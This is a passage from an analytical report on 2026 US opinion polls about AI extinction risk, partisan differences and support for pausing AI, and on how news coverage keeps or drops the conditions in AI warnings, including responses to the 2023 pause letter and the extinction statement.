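Polls can also show how many people dismiss the warnings. In Public First's poll, 26 per cent said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are trying to make their products seem powerful or important, while about half said the leaders genuinely believe the warning. Landymore adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none. So in mid-September, both grounds for dismissing a warning as fantasy, an insincere speaker and a practically impossible harm, were minority views.

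Between 26 and 48 per cent of people hold at least one of these views, depending on how much the two minorities overlap. But some people who regard the warnings as marketing may still think the danger is real.

Two weeks later Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some 45 per cent had none at all, 29 per cent had "not so much" and only 3 per cent had a lot. Public First's results suggest that many of those who distrust the leaders still think their warnings about extinction are sincere. About 50 per cent of people think so, and if both polls describe the same public, at least roughly a quarter of the population must hold both views (74 + 50 − 100 = 24). For some of these people, the warning may even cause the distrust, since the person giving it is building the thing he warns about.

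When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many people who say they are concerned about AI and human survival may therefore be thinking of terrorists or hostile governments, whereas AI researchers mostly warn about losing control of the systems themselves.

### Priorities and top issues

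AP-NORC's question about human control drew the broadest agreement in the first table. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about as many people wanted the government to protect workers. Most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy highly important, and about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. Respondents could call every goal important, so the question doesn't show what they would give up for human control.

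People can want human control over AI without fearing extinction. They may want a human to make the final decision on a mortgage or a prison sentence. In YouGov's spring survey, three times as many people were very concerned about declining human oversight as about the end of the human race.

Voters in The Argument's poll could name only two top issues. Extinction by AI seemed likely to 27 per cent of voters, but most of them, 25 per cent of all voters, did not name AI. That leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and named AI. Since 6 per cent named AI in total, about two thirds of those who named it did not think extinction likely, and presumably had jobs or something else in mind.

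The same figures allow a more revealing comparison:

- Among voters who thought extinction likely, about 7 per cent named AI as a top issue (2 ÷ 27).
- Among all other voters, about 5 per cent did (4 ÷ 73).

The published percentages are rounded, so the true difference could be somewhat larger or nonexistent, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make very little difference to whether a voter ranks AI as a top issue. Campaigners who focus on convincing people that the danger is real could succeed and still see little political effect.

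The data don't support the magazine's headline, which attributes this to voters who "don't care". Voters may care but rank AI third, or expect extinction only in the distant future. They may also think their vote won't affect the risk. In AP-NORC's poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, but 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to base their vote on it, however serious the issue is.

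Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger of AI will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. He compares it with the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States. Ending *Roe* was already unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If he is right, AI could quickly become a priority for voters after a disaster. The comparison might hold for a smaller AI disaster, but not for an existential catastrophe, which would leave voters no chance to punish politicians as they could after *Roe* fell.

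The September warnings did not make AI the top issue in the November midterm elections. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports an October Pew Research Center poll in which the economy came first. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading issues. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which living costs and the economy ranked well ahead of AI.

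The same article mentions a poll in which 72 per cent of people opposed an AI data centre in their own community. AI can matter in local politics, but for reasons that have little to do with extinction. None of the October polls repeated The Argument's question about the top two issues, so they don't show whether the share choosing AI has risen from 6 per cent in June.

### Differences between the parties

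Concern about extinction by AI used to be about equally common among liberals and conservatives, but it has become much more common among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent in September 2026.

The gap between left and right depends on the question, as the table shows. One row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a poll conducted for *The Economist* on 18–21 September. The groups differ slightly between rows because some pollsters divided people by party and others by ideology or 2024 vote.

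| View | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
| Pause AI development | Harris voters 58% | Trump voters 44% | 14 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (September 2026) | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
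| AI is developing too fast | Democrats 76% | Republicans 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |

On other questions, supporters of the two parties barely differ. Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to choose "almost certain" in Public First's poll, and AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans favoured making human control a priority. A politician who wanted support from both parties would do better to promote human control than to make a claim about how serious the risks are.

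The gap may exist because people follow their own side's politicians. President Trump has dismissed warnings of existential risk and opposes a slowdown, so a Republican who calls the risks very serious is implicitly disagreeing with him. But liberals may also have become more hostile to technology companies, and these polls can't distinguish the two explanations. They do suggest that many people's answers depend on more than their view of the technology.

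### Support for stopping, pausing and slowing down

Poll questions about AI policy often include conditions that questions about extinction leave out. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30 per cent of respondents chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 per cent chose to slow down.

"Until" makes the first answer conditional. A respondent who believes experts could evaluate a system within a month is choosing a short delay, while one who believes nobody knows how to evaluate it is choosing an indefinite ban. The option also requires only that safety can be evaluated, and doesn't specify what should happen if the evaluation goes badly. The summary "30 per cent want to stop AI" omits the condition, just as a headline may omit the condition from a warning.

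Other pollsters found more support for a halt. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

| Poll | How people could answer | Support for a stop or pause |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Could support both a pause "until safety is proven" and slow, regulated development | Just under two thirds |
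| Public First | Pause, because AI is "good enough", or continue, because of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% |

The Institute's version had about twice the support of Quinnipiac's, even though proof of safety is a stricter condition than the ability to evaluate it. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac made people choose one policy and the Institute did not. Nearly three quarters of the Institute's respondents supported slow and heavily regulated development, so many must have endorsed both that and stopping. Most of Quinnipiac's respondents who wanted some restraint chose slowing down. Quinnipiac's 30 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many people like stopping best, but it underestimates how many would accept it.

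CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, summarizes its own poll in similar terms: most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but they want to slow development rather than stop it. Public First's poll can't confirm this, because it offered only a pause or continued development. People who wanted slower progress without a pause had to choose the nearer of the two answers or neither. The Express Tribune nevertheless describes the Public First result as support for slowing down.

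The most popular proposal was to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", which 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported and 9 per cent opposed. The phrase "even if" introduces a drawback that supporters must accept, not a condition on the policy, so the result is more informative than approval of safety alone. But slower development is hardly a drawback for the 77 per cent who already wanted development to slow down or stop. A harder test would mention a drawback they might mind, such as a delayed medical treatment or the loss of an American lead over China.

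### Comparisons across 8 September 2026

From about 8 September 2026, AI researchers and then company heads gave a series of prominent warnings. Measuring the effect of these warnings on opinion would require polls with the same question and similar samples from shortly before and after that date, and there are few such polls.

In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53 per cent in the poll Quinnipiac released on 30 September, which it describes as following the recent warnings. A fall of two points is too small to distinguish from no change. The result is also weak evidence of whether people believed the warnings, because they can become more worried about extinction without expecting AI to make their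 own daily lives worse.

YouGov's series on the end of the human race addresses the subject of the warnings. Total concern was already rising in 2025, from 37 per cent in March to 43 per cent in June (YouGov, 2025), and it reached 45 per cent in spring 2026. The comparison of liberals and conservatives runs into September 2026, but it starts in 2023, so it can't show how much of the liberals' 19-point rise occurred after the warnings.

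Some poll results cannot be compared because the questions differ. Before the warnings, Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans had "a lot" or "some" trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. After them, Quinnipiac's figure for trust in AI leaders was 24 per cent. The answers use almost the same words, but Gallup asked about every business that uses AI, including local banks, while Quinnipiac asked about the people who run a few AI companies. The three-point difference is therefore not evidence that the warnings damaged trust.

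Even two perfectly matched polls would not show what caused a change in opinion. In mid-September, reports about the Hugging Face hack were still appearing, the midterm campaign was under way, and President Trump was publicly rejecting a slowdown. Opinion had also been souring already. In trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 per cent. A further rise in September could have been a continuation of that trend.

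A flat result would be just as hard to interpret, partly because the questions leave out the condition. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown, a listener might have concluded that unimpeded development was more dangerous than she had thought, but also less likely to continue. The first conclusion raises her overall probability of catastrophe and the second lowers it, so she could have taken the warning seriously and still given the pollster the same answer as before.

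## How news media report warnings about AI

Poll results don't show which version of a warning the respondents had heard. One person may have read a researcher's full statement, including its condition and probability, while another saw only a headline. Content analyses, in which researchers sort large numbers of articles by fixed rules, can show which versions news outlets published. Several teams have analysed AI news this way, but none of the articles they studied was published after October 2024, so their results cover the arrival of ChatGPT and the first open letters about AI risk but not the warnings of September 2026.

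### How much coverage concerns existential risk

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen concludes from his reading of the research that reporters mostly follow the industry's lead and often accept its claims. He also describes technologists who privately complain of the opposite, that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". In a 2018 study of British news that he cites, nearly 60 per cent of articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. But most of the research he draws on predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether existential risk came to dominate the news once company heads began to warn of it.

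For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 42,853 articles whose text they could retrieve, 16,312 reported at least one harm or risk. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarize these harms and risks and sort them into categories. They checked its sorting against 1,060 summaries that two of the researchers had sorted by hand. One article could fall into several categories.

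| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

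In this sample, existential risk appeared in about 7 per cent of the articles that reported harms and in less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles. Economic risks appeared more than three times as often.

Sorting errors are unlikely to change that conclusion. GPT-4o identified at least 70 per cent of the summaries that the researchers had placed in each category. If it missed 30 per cent of the existential ones and added none by mistake, the true share would still be only about 10 per cent. The sample is a bigger limitation. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge for access are probably under-represented. They also weighted every article equally, so a front-page story about extinction counts as much as a brief item that few people read.

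The share of coverage about existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent, and was 6.7 per cent in North America. It was somewhat higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent).

A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), sorted 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into the seven categories of an MIT risk catalogue. Coverage differed considerably by country, with socioeconomic and environmental harms appearing in 45 per cent of the South African articles but 25 per cent of the Israeli ones. In the United States, 20 per cent of articles fell under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", but that figure covers ordinary malfunctions as well as extinction, so it is not a measure of existential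 risk coverage alone.

American outlets also covered this category differently depending on their politics. Left-leaning outlets described AI as unreliable, with guardrails that users can easily break, while right-leaning outlets described AI capable enough to wipe out humanity. Someone who mostly reads that AI doesn't work well may find it hard to take a warning seriously about what happens if it becomes extremely capable. Yet in YouGov's polls, concern about extinction rose between 2023 and 2026 among liberals but not among conservatives. Either the coverage has changed since 2024, or people's views depend more on things other than coverage.

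### More warnings and vaguer dangers

Warnings about AI can become much more common in the news while existential risk takes up a small share of coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage from the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with coverage from the six months after it. The study used 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Software labelled the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI according to the kinds of situation they described. For example, it labelled "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" as "Warning" and marked the artists as the speaker.

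The share of labels that were "Warning" tripled, and the sites published more than six times as many AI articles, so the number of warnings must have risen roughly twentyfold. The increase in articles may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. This should affect the shares in the table less. The last two rows come from 400 sentences about danger that two people coded by hand, and the ranges show where they disagreed.

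| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related label | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a very broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift partly to specific dangers, such as fraud with AI-written emails, and partly to more frequent references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without further explanation.

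A phrase such as "AI risks" leaves out both the harm and the condition under which it would occur. Readers can't ask how likely the condition is, or what would prevent it, because they don't know what is supposed to happen. They may imagine a harm from a film or a recent story about deepfakes.

The labels do not show how many of the warnings were conditional. The software examined only sentences that named AI or ChatGPT, so it would have missed a condition in a following sentence that called the technology "it".

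Frequent warnings may also reflect the habits of the press more than its view of AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models judged each article's tone. About 33 per cent of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. But 41 per cent of North American articles on other subjects were negative.

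North American stories about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman controlled for tone, the gap shrank to 5 points. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since a warning itself makes an article more negative. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing, and it suggests that North American readers saw warnings about AI among a lot of other bad news, which may make any single warning easier to ignore.

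### When "if" becomes "when"

A news story can also remove a condition by treating it as certain to hold. In *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen examined AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. In all three, they found a recurring language of "open-ended technological inevitability", which presents AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain.

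Some readers believe that nobody can stop companies from building superintelligence. When they read the warning "If companies build superintelligence, they could lose control of it," they take "if" to mean "when". In the earlier worked example, that belief raises the overall probability of a catastrophe from 0.128 to 0.2. These readers become more worried but see less reason to act, because they think stopping is impossible, even though it would still reduce the risk just as much.

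The "open-ended" part of the phrase leaves room for other conditions. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable can still accept that the danger depends on whether companies test their systems or governments regulate them. Coverage of this kind is therefore compatible with warnings used to argue for safety rules, but it undermines those used to argue for a halt.

Magalhães accepts that technology companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid. But he argues that journalists served those companies' interests by presenting AI as inevitable, and should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. This is partly a judgement about what newspapers ought to do. The University of Manchester gives no figures for how often the newspapers described AI as inevitable, or how often they did so alongside warnings. The three newspapers also compared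 AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, and neither comparison has to suggest inevitability; governments have limited nuclear weapons by treaty, for example.

Researchers have also linked hype to the idea that AI is inevitable. According to a summary by UMass Amherst, an article in *Digital Journalism* argues that journalists can reinforce this idea through how they portray AI and how they use it themselves. The article presents an argument about how hype works and does not count news stories.

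Some coverage presents the danger as conditional. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) analysed 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles published between 2019 and July 2024, and identified six main narratives about big data and AI. One of them, "AI versus human", includes the threat of extinction and was about equally prominent in both languages. In that narrative, the danger comes from unrestrained corporate development and from the use of AI in war. "Unrestrained" implies that restraint would help. However, the same narrative often features a race between companies or countries, which may lead readers to conclude that nobody can risk stopping.

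Journalists may pick up the language of inevitability from the people they interview. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023, with a computer analysis of almost 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts and 371,312 newspaper articles published from January 2018 to June 2024. Many of the professionals thought that developers would inevitably keep making systems larger. One expected people to "keep pushing for the scale, whether that's good or bad". Another dismissed alarming language without considering any conditions attached to it, saying that words such as "catastrophic" made them "switch off completely".

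Anthis and colleagues suggest that messages lose detail as they spread. In their hypothetical example, a speaker says that superintelligence is coming, so governments need to regulate the industry strictly. The public remembers only that superintelligence is coming, which excites investors and speeds up the development that the speaker wanted to slow. They also mention a real case: Sam Altman has described Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is a single anecdote, and they did not measure how often messages change in this way.

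Their example begins with a flat prediction, so the shortened version is something the speaker really said. Speakers can avoid this by putting the condition first. Nobody could get "superintelligence is coming" by cutting off the end of "If companies build superintelligence without regulation, they could lose control of it".

A headline's grammar can also hide a condition. *AnthroScore* (2024) reports that news headlines describe AI in more humanlike terms than research abstracts do, even when the comparison is limited to papers the news articles cite. In the most humanlike headlines, AI "says", "beats" or "fools". The study did not examine hedges or warnings, but a headline such as "AI could wipe out humanity" makes AI the actor and leaves out the companies whose decisions determine whether the condition holds.

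### Hedges in science and health news

Researchers have studied whether caveats reach the public in science and health news, but not in warnings about AI. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. About 40 per cent of the releases contained more direct advice than the paper, and 33 per cent contained a stronger claim about cause and effect. Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases before journalists wrote their stories.

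Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, repeated the exercise with 534 press releases from scientific journals and 582 news stories. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 80 per cent of the resulting stories did too, compared with 26 per cent when the release did not. The researchers looked at the headline and first two sentences of each story, the part that most readers see.

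They then combined both sets of releases to study caveats, such as a statement that more research is needed. Only about 15 per cent of releases contained one, but journalists often kept a caveat when the source supplied it. The odds that a news story would include a caveat were about 9.5 times higher when the release had one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10 per cent of stories included a caveat when the release had none, about 51 per cent would include one when the release did.

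It is less clear whether caveats reduce a source's coverage. Journalists covered 48 per cent of the releases whose advice had a caveat and 56 per cent of those whose advice had none. Sumner and colleagues found no evidence of a real difference, but only 29 of these releases had a caveat, so the margin of error is about 20 points either way and caveats could still reduce coverage substantially. The result also doesn't show whether readers prefer stories without caveats. There is some reason to think they might, because people in experiments by Juanchich and colleagues found extreme predictions more interesting.

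Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, used software to match 6,586 findings in paper abstracts with descriptions of the same findings in American news. On average, the news descriptions sounded less certain than the abstracts, contrary to the common belief that journalists make science sound more certain. Journalists often made numbers vaguer, for example by writing "roughly", but they were also more likely to drop researchers' expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect".

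Pei and Jurgens took the news descriptions from sentences containing words such as "find" or "conclude". Many headlines lack such words, so the result is weak evidence of whether headlines keep hedges. Health news also differs from AI warnings in ways that could matter. A medical claim usually starts in a peer-reviewed paper, but an AI warning may start in an interview or a social media post. Editors may also be more tempted to shorten a sentence about human extinction than one about vitamin D.

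### Tracking a condition from speaker to headline

No published study appears to have compared AI warnings with the news stories about them to see whether the stories keep the conditions and hedges. Some methods used to study AI news would remove the evidence. Before their computer analysis, Anthis and colleagues removed all numbers, along with very common words, which normally include "if". Paganoni and Becerra kept only nouns for theirs, which excludes "could" and "unless". These steps make it easier to identify what articles are about, but they also make a conditional warning look the same as a prediction.

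Pei and Jurgens come closer to what is needed because they recorded certainty about six aspects of a finding, including its probability and any condition on which it depends. One of their examples is a claim that cancer could be cured if a medicine "can be made shelf-stable". However, their software was poor at recognizing uncertain conditions, which were rare in its training data, so people would probably have to do much of the coding of AI warnings by hand.

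Suppose a researcher says, "If companies race ahead, AI could kill millions." Coders could sort headlines about this statement as follows:

| Invented headline | Condition | Hedge | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could kill millions if companies race ahead | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| AI could kill millions | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| AI will kill millions if companies race ahead | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| AI could kill millions when companies race ahead | Treated as certain | Kept | Kept |
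| Companies are racing ahead with AI that could kill millions | Stated as fact | Kept | Kept |
| Researcher warns of AI risks | Lost | Lost | Vague |

The fifth headline resembles the conjunctive reading because it reports the condition as already happening. Counting hedges would not reveal this, since the headline still contains "could".

Coders would need the speaker's original words for every story, or they might blame a journalist for omitting a condition the speaker never stated. They would also need a rule for conditions that don't use "if", such as "without proper safeguards", and should record any probability or date. Coding the headline, the opening and the rest of the article separately would help, because a condition in the tenth paragraph reaches only people who read that far.

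The results would help show where misunderstanding arises. If speakers usually state a condition and headlines usually omit it, editors could do the most to fix the problem. If most original statements already lack the condition, better headlines would make little difference. If most headlines include it, any misunderstanding must arise among readers, and only a comprehension test could detect it.

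## Responses to open letters and to a book, 2023 to 2025

Anyone can compare the original wording of four widely discussed texts about AI with how journalists, officials and critics interpreted them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter in March 2023 asking for a pause and a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety, also a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

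| Text | Condition | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Develop powerful AI "only once we are confident" that its risks are manageable | Stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months |
| Extinction statement | None stated | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| Book | Somebody builds superintelligence with roughly today's understanding of AI | Nobody should build it |
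| Prohibition statement | Keep the prohibition at least until scientists agree on safety and the public supports going ahead | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023 and made the news a week later. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the textbook author Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. Communications of the ACM noted that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed.

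The letter warns that AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", with the implied condition that laboratories continue their "out-of-control race". Its most alarming passage consists of questions, such as whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". These don't state how likely the harm is, so readers have to guess. The letter also proposes a rule that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable.

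If nobody is confident after six months, the rule requires a longer wait. Fortune (2023) opened its report with a "six-month moratorium", and the story's web address contains "6 month ban". Both phrases omit "at least" and the rule, so they describe a fixed period that would end regardless of what the laboratories had learned. "Ban" also sounds broader than the request. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

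The first official American reply came at a White House briefing on 30 March (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. Jean-Pierre said that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed several of the letter's concerns and that a "comprehensive process" was under way.

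Doocy then moved from the letter to a more extreme essay that Yudkowsky had just published in *Time*. He told Jean-Pierre that, according to an expert, "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". People laughed. He asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, and then repeated the line about everyone dying, this time without mentioning a pause. The next reporter apologized for turning to "a little more serious topic".

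Yudkowsky's condition was that somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". In his questions, Doocy first changed this condition to the lack of a pause and then dropped it. He also introduced self-awareness, a familiar theme from films. Jean-Pierre was also joking about Doocy's delivery, so the laughter doesn't show that the reporters thought the danger absurd. But Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* presented the exchange as a comic one about a "Robot Apocalypse", though the letter had not mentioned robots.

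### Why people signed

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, they sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the letter's request and reasons were both wrong, but expected it to have an impact on the public.

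Other signatories hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, or to make regulators act. Shani Murray reports that Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, signed the letter on the first day though he doubted that a real pause was feasible.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their study for a university course and heard only from people who chose to reply. Signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Even so, the interviews are a reason not to treat signatures as forecasts. A reader who sees thousands of names under an alarming letter may conclude that thousands of experts expect a catastrophe, when many may have signed because they worried about misinformation or careless engineering.

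### "Science fiction" and present harms

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan attacked the letter within days in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They wrote that science fiction has "primed us to think of terminators and killer robots". That may explain why the fear comes easily, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. They went beyond dismissing the warning as fantasy, accepting that people need to think about AI's long-term effects and giving reasons for doubt. For example, they argued that GPT-4's high scores on human exams revealed little about how useful it was in practice.

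Accused of hype, the institute replied that no natural law prevents AI from matching the best humans at almost any task. It conceded that it might be wrong about how soon this would happen, but wrote that if it was right, "the implications for our society are profound". This responds to people who call the danger impossible but not to those who call it unlikely, because the absence of a known barrier doesn't establish how likely the danger is.

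Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that a pause could contain the technology. They argued that language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, that many people know how to make them, and that a model comparable to GPT-3 could already run on a laptop. This is reasoned disagreement about the remedy, but it doesn't fully address the request, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and very few companies could train those. The objection is stronger over a longer period, because falling costs let more developers reach any given level of capability.

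They also complained that worries about existential risk had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from real problems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the influential "Stochastic Parrots" paper about the harms of language models, made a similar point. The letter had cited their work. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". A summary on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations" that use automated systems.

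In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute suggested in its FAQs that regulators could set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is a workable answer to her second point.

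The institute listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among its own concerns and argued that present harms and the risks of more advanced AI are "not mutually exclusive". The letter did not ignore present harms altogether, since it asked for liability for harm caused by AI. But some critics say that warning about one danger draws attention away from another, which could happen even if the institute cares about both. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this among individual readers, though they did not test legislators or newspapers.

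Some researchers refused to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, said her working group believed that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both need urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

The complaint about distraction is therefore mostly a reasoned disagreement about priorities. A person can understand the warning, give it some probability and still think regulators should first stop landlords and police forces from using biased software.

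### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, declared in 22 words that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside" dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no condition, probability, date or mechanism. Strictly speaking, it is a claim about priorities that assumes the risk exists, not a conditional warning.

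The Center for AI Safety kept its statement short on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the specific risks or the steps to take, and that a list of 30 possible measures "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). The statement's introduction adds that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the signatures would show them how many others agreed. The intended audience thus included other experts as well as the public.

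More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the time of Roose's report, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The pause letter had attracted few signatures from the leading laboratories. Company heads who signed it would have been asking their own staff to stop work, while the extinction statement committed them to nothing specific. This suggests that vague wording widens support, though it also makes that support less informative.

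Readers and journalists had to supply what the statement left out. Roose wrote that the technology "might one day" threaten humanity, which adds a hedge and a vague date. He also explained that some people expect AI to cause large disruptions within a few years "if nothing is done to slow it down", a condition that is not in the statement. Associated Press' *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) instead strengthened the claim, from a risk that deserves attention to a threat by AI itself.

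Several writers also turned a comparison of priority into one of likelihood or severity. The headline of Bove (2023), *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, refers to a risk of extinction "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare". Two dangers can deserve equal priority without being equally likely or severe, for instance because one is cheaper to reduce or has received less attention. The exaggeration was already in the press release, as in the health news that Sumner and colleagues studied. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was titled "Top AI Scientists Warn: Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

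In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the signatories' one-sentence statement in full to the European Parliament, directly after a remark about AI's "very real threats" (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address*). She then urged Parliament to adopt the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, as soon as possible, and proposed an international panel of experts like the one for climate change. She also offered start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers, which would speed up some AI development. The signatories had not asked for any specific policy, so almost any policy could serve as a response.

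### The missing mechanism

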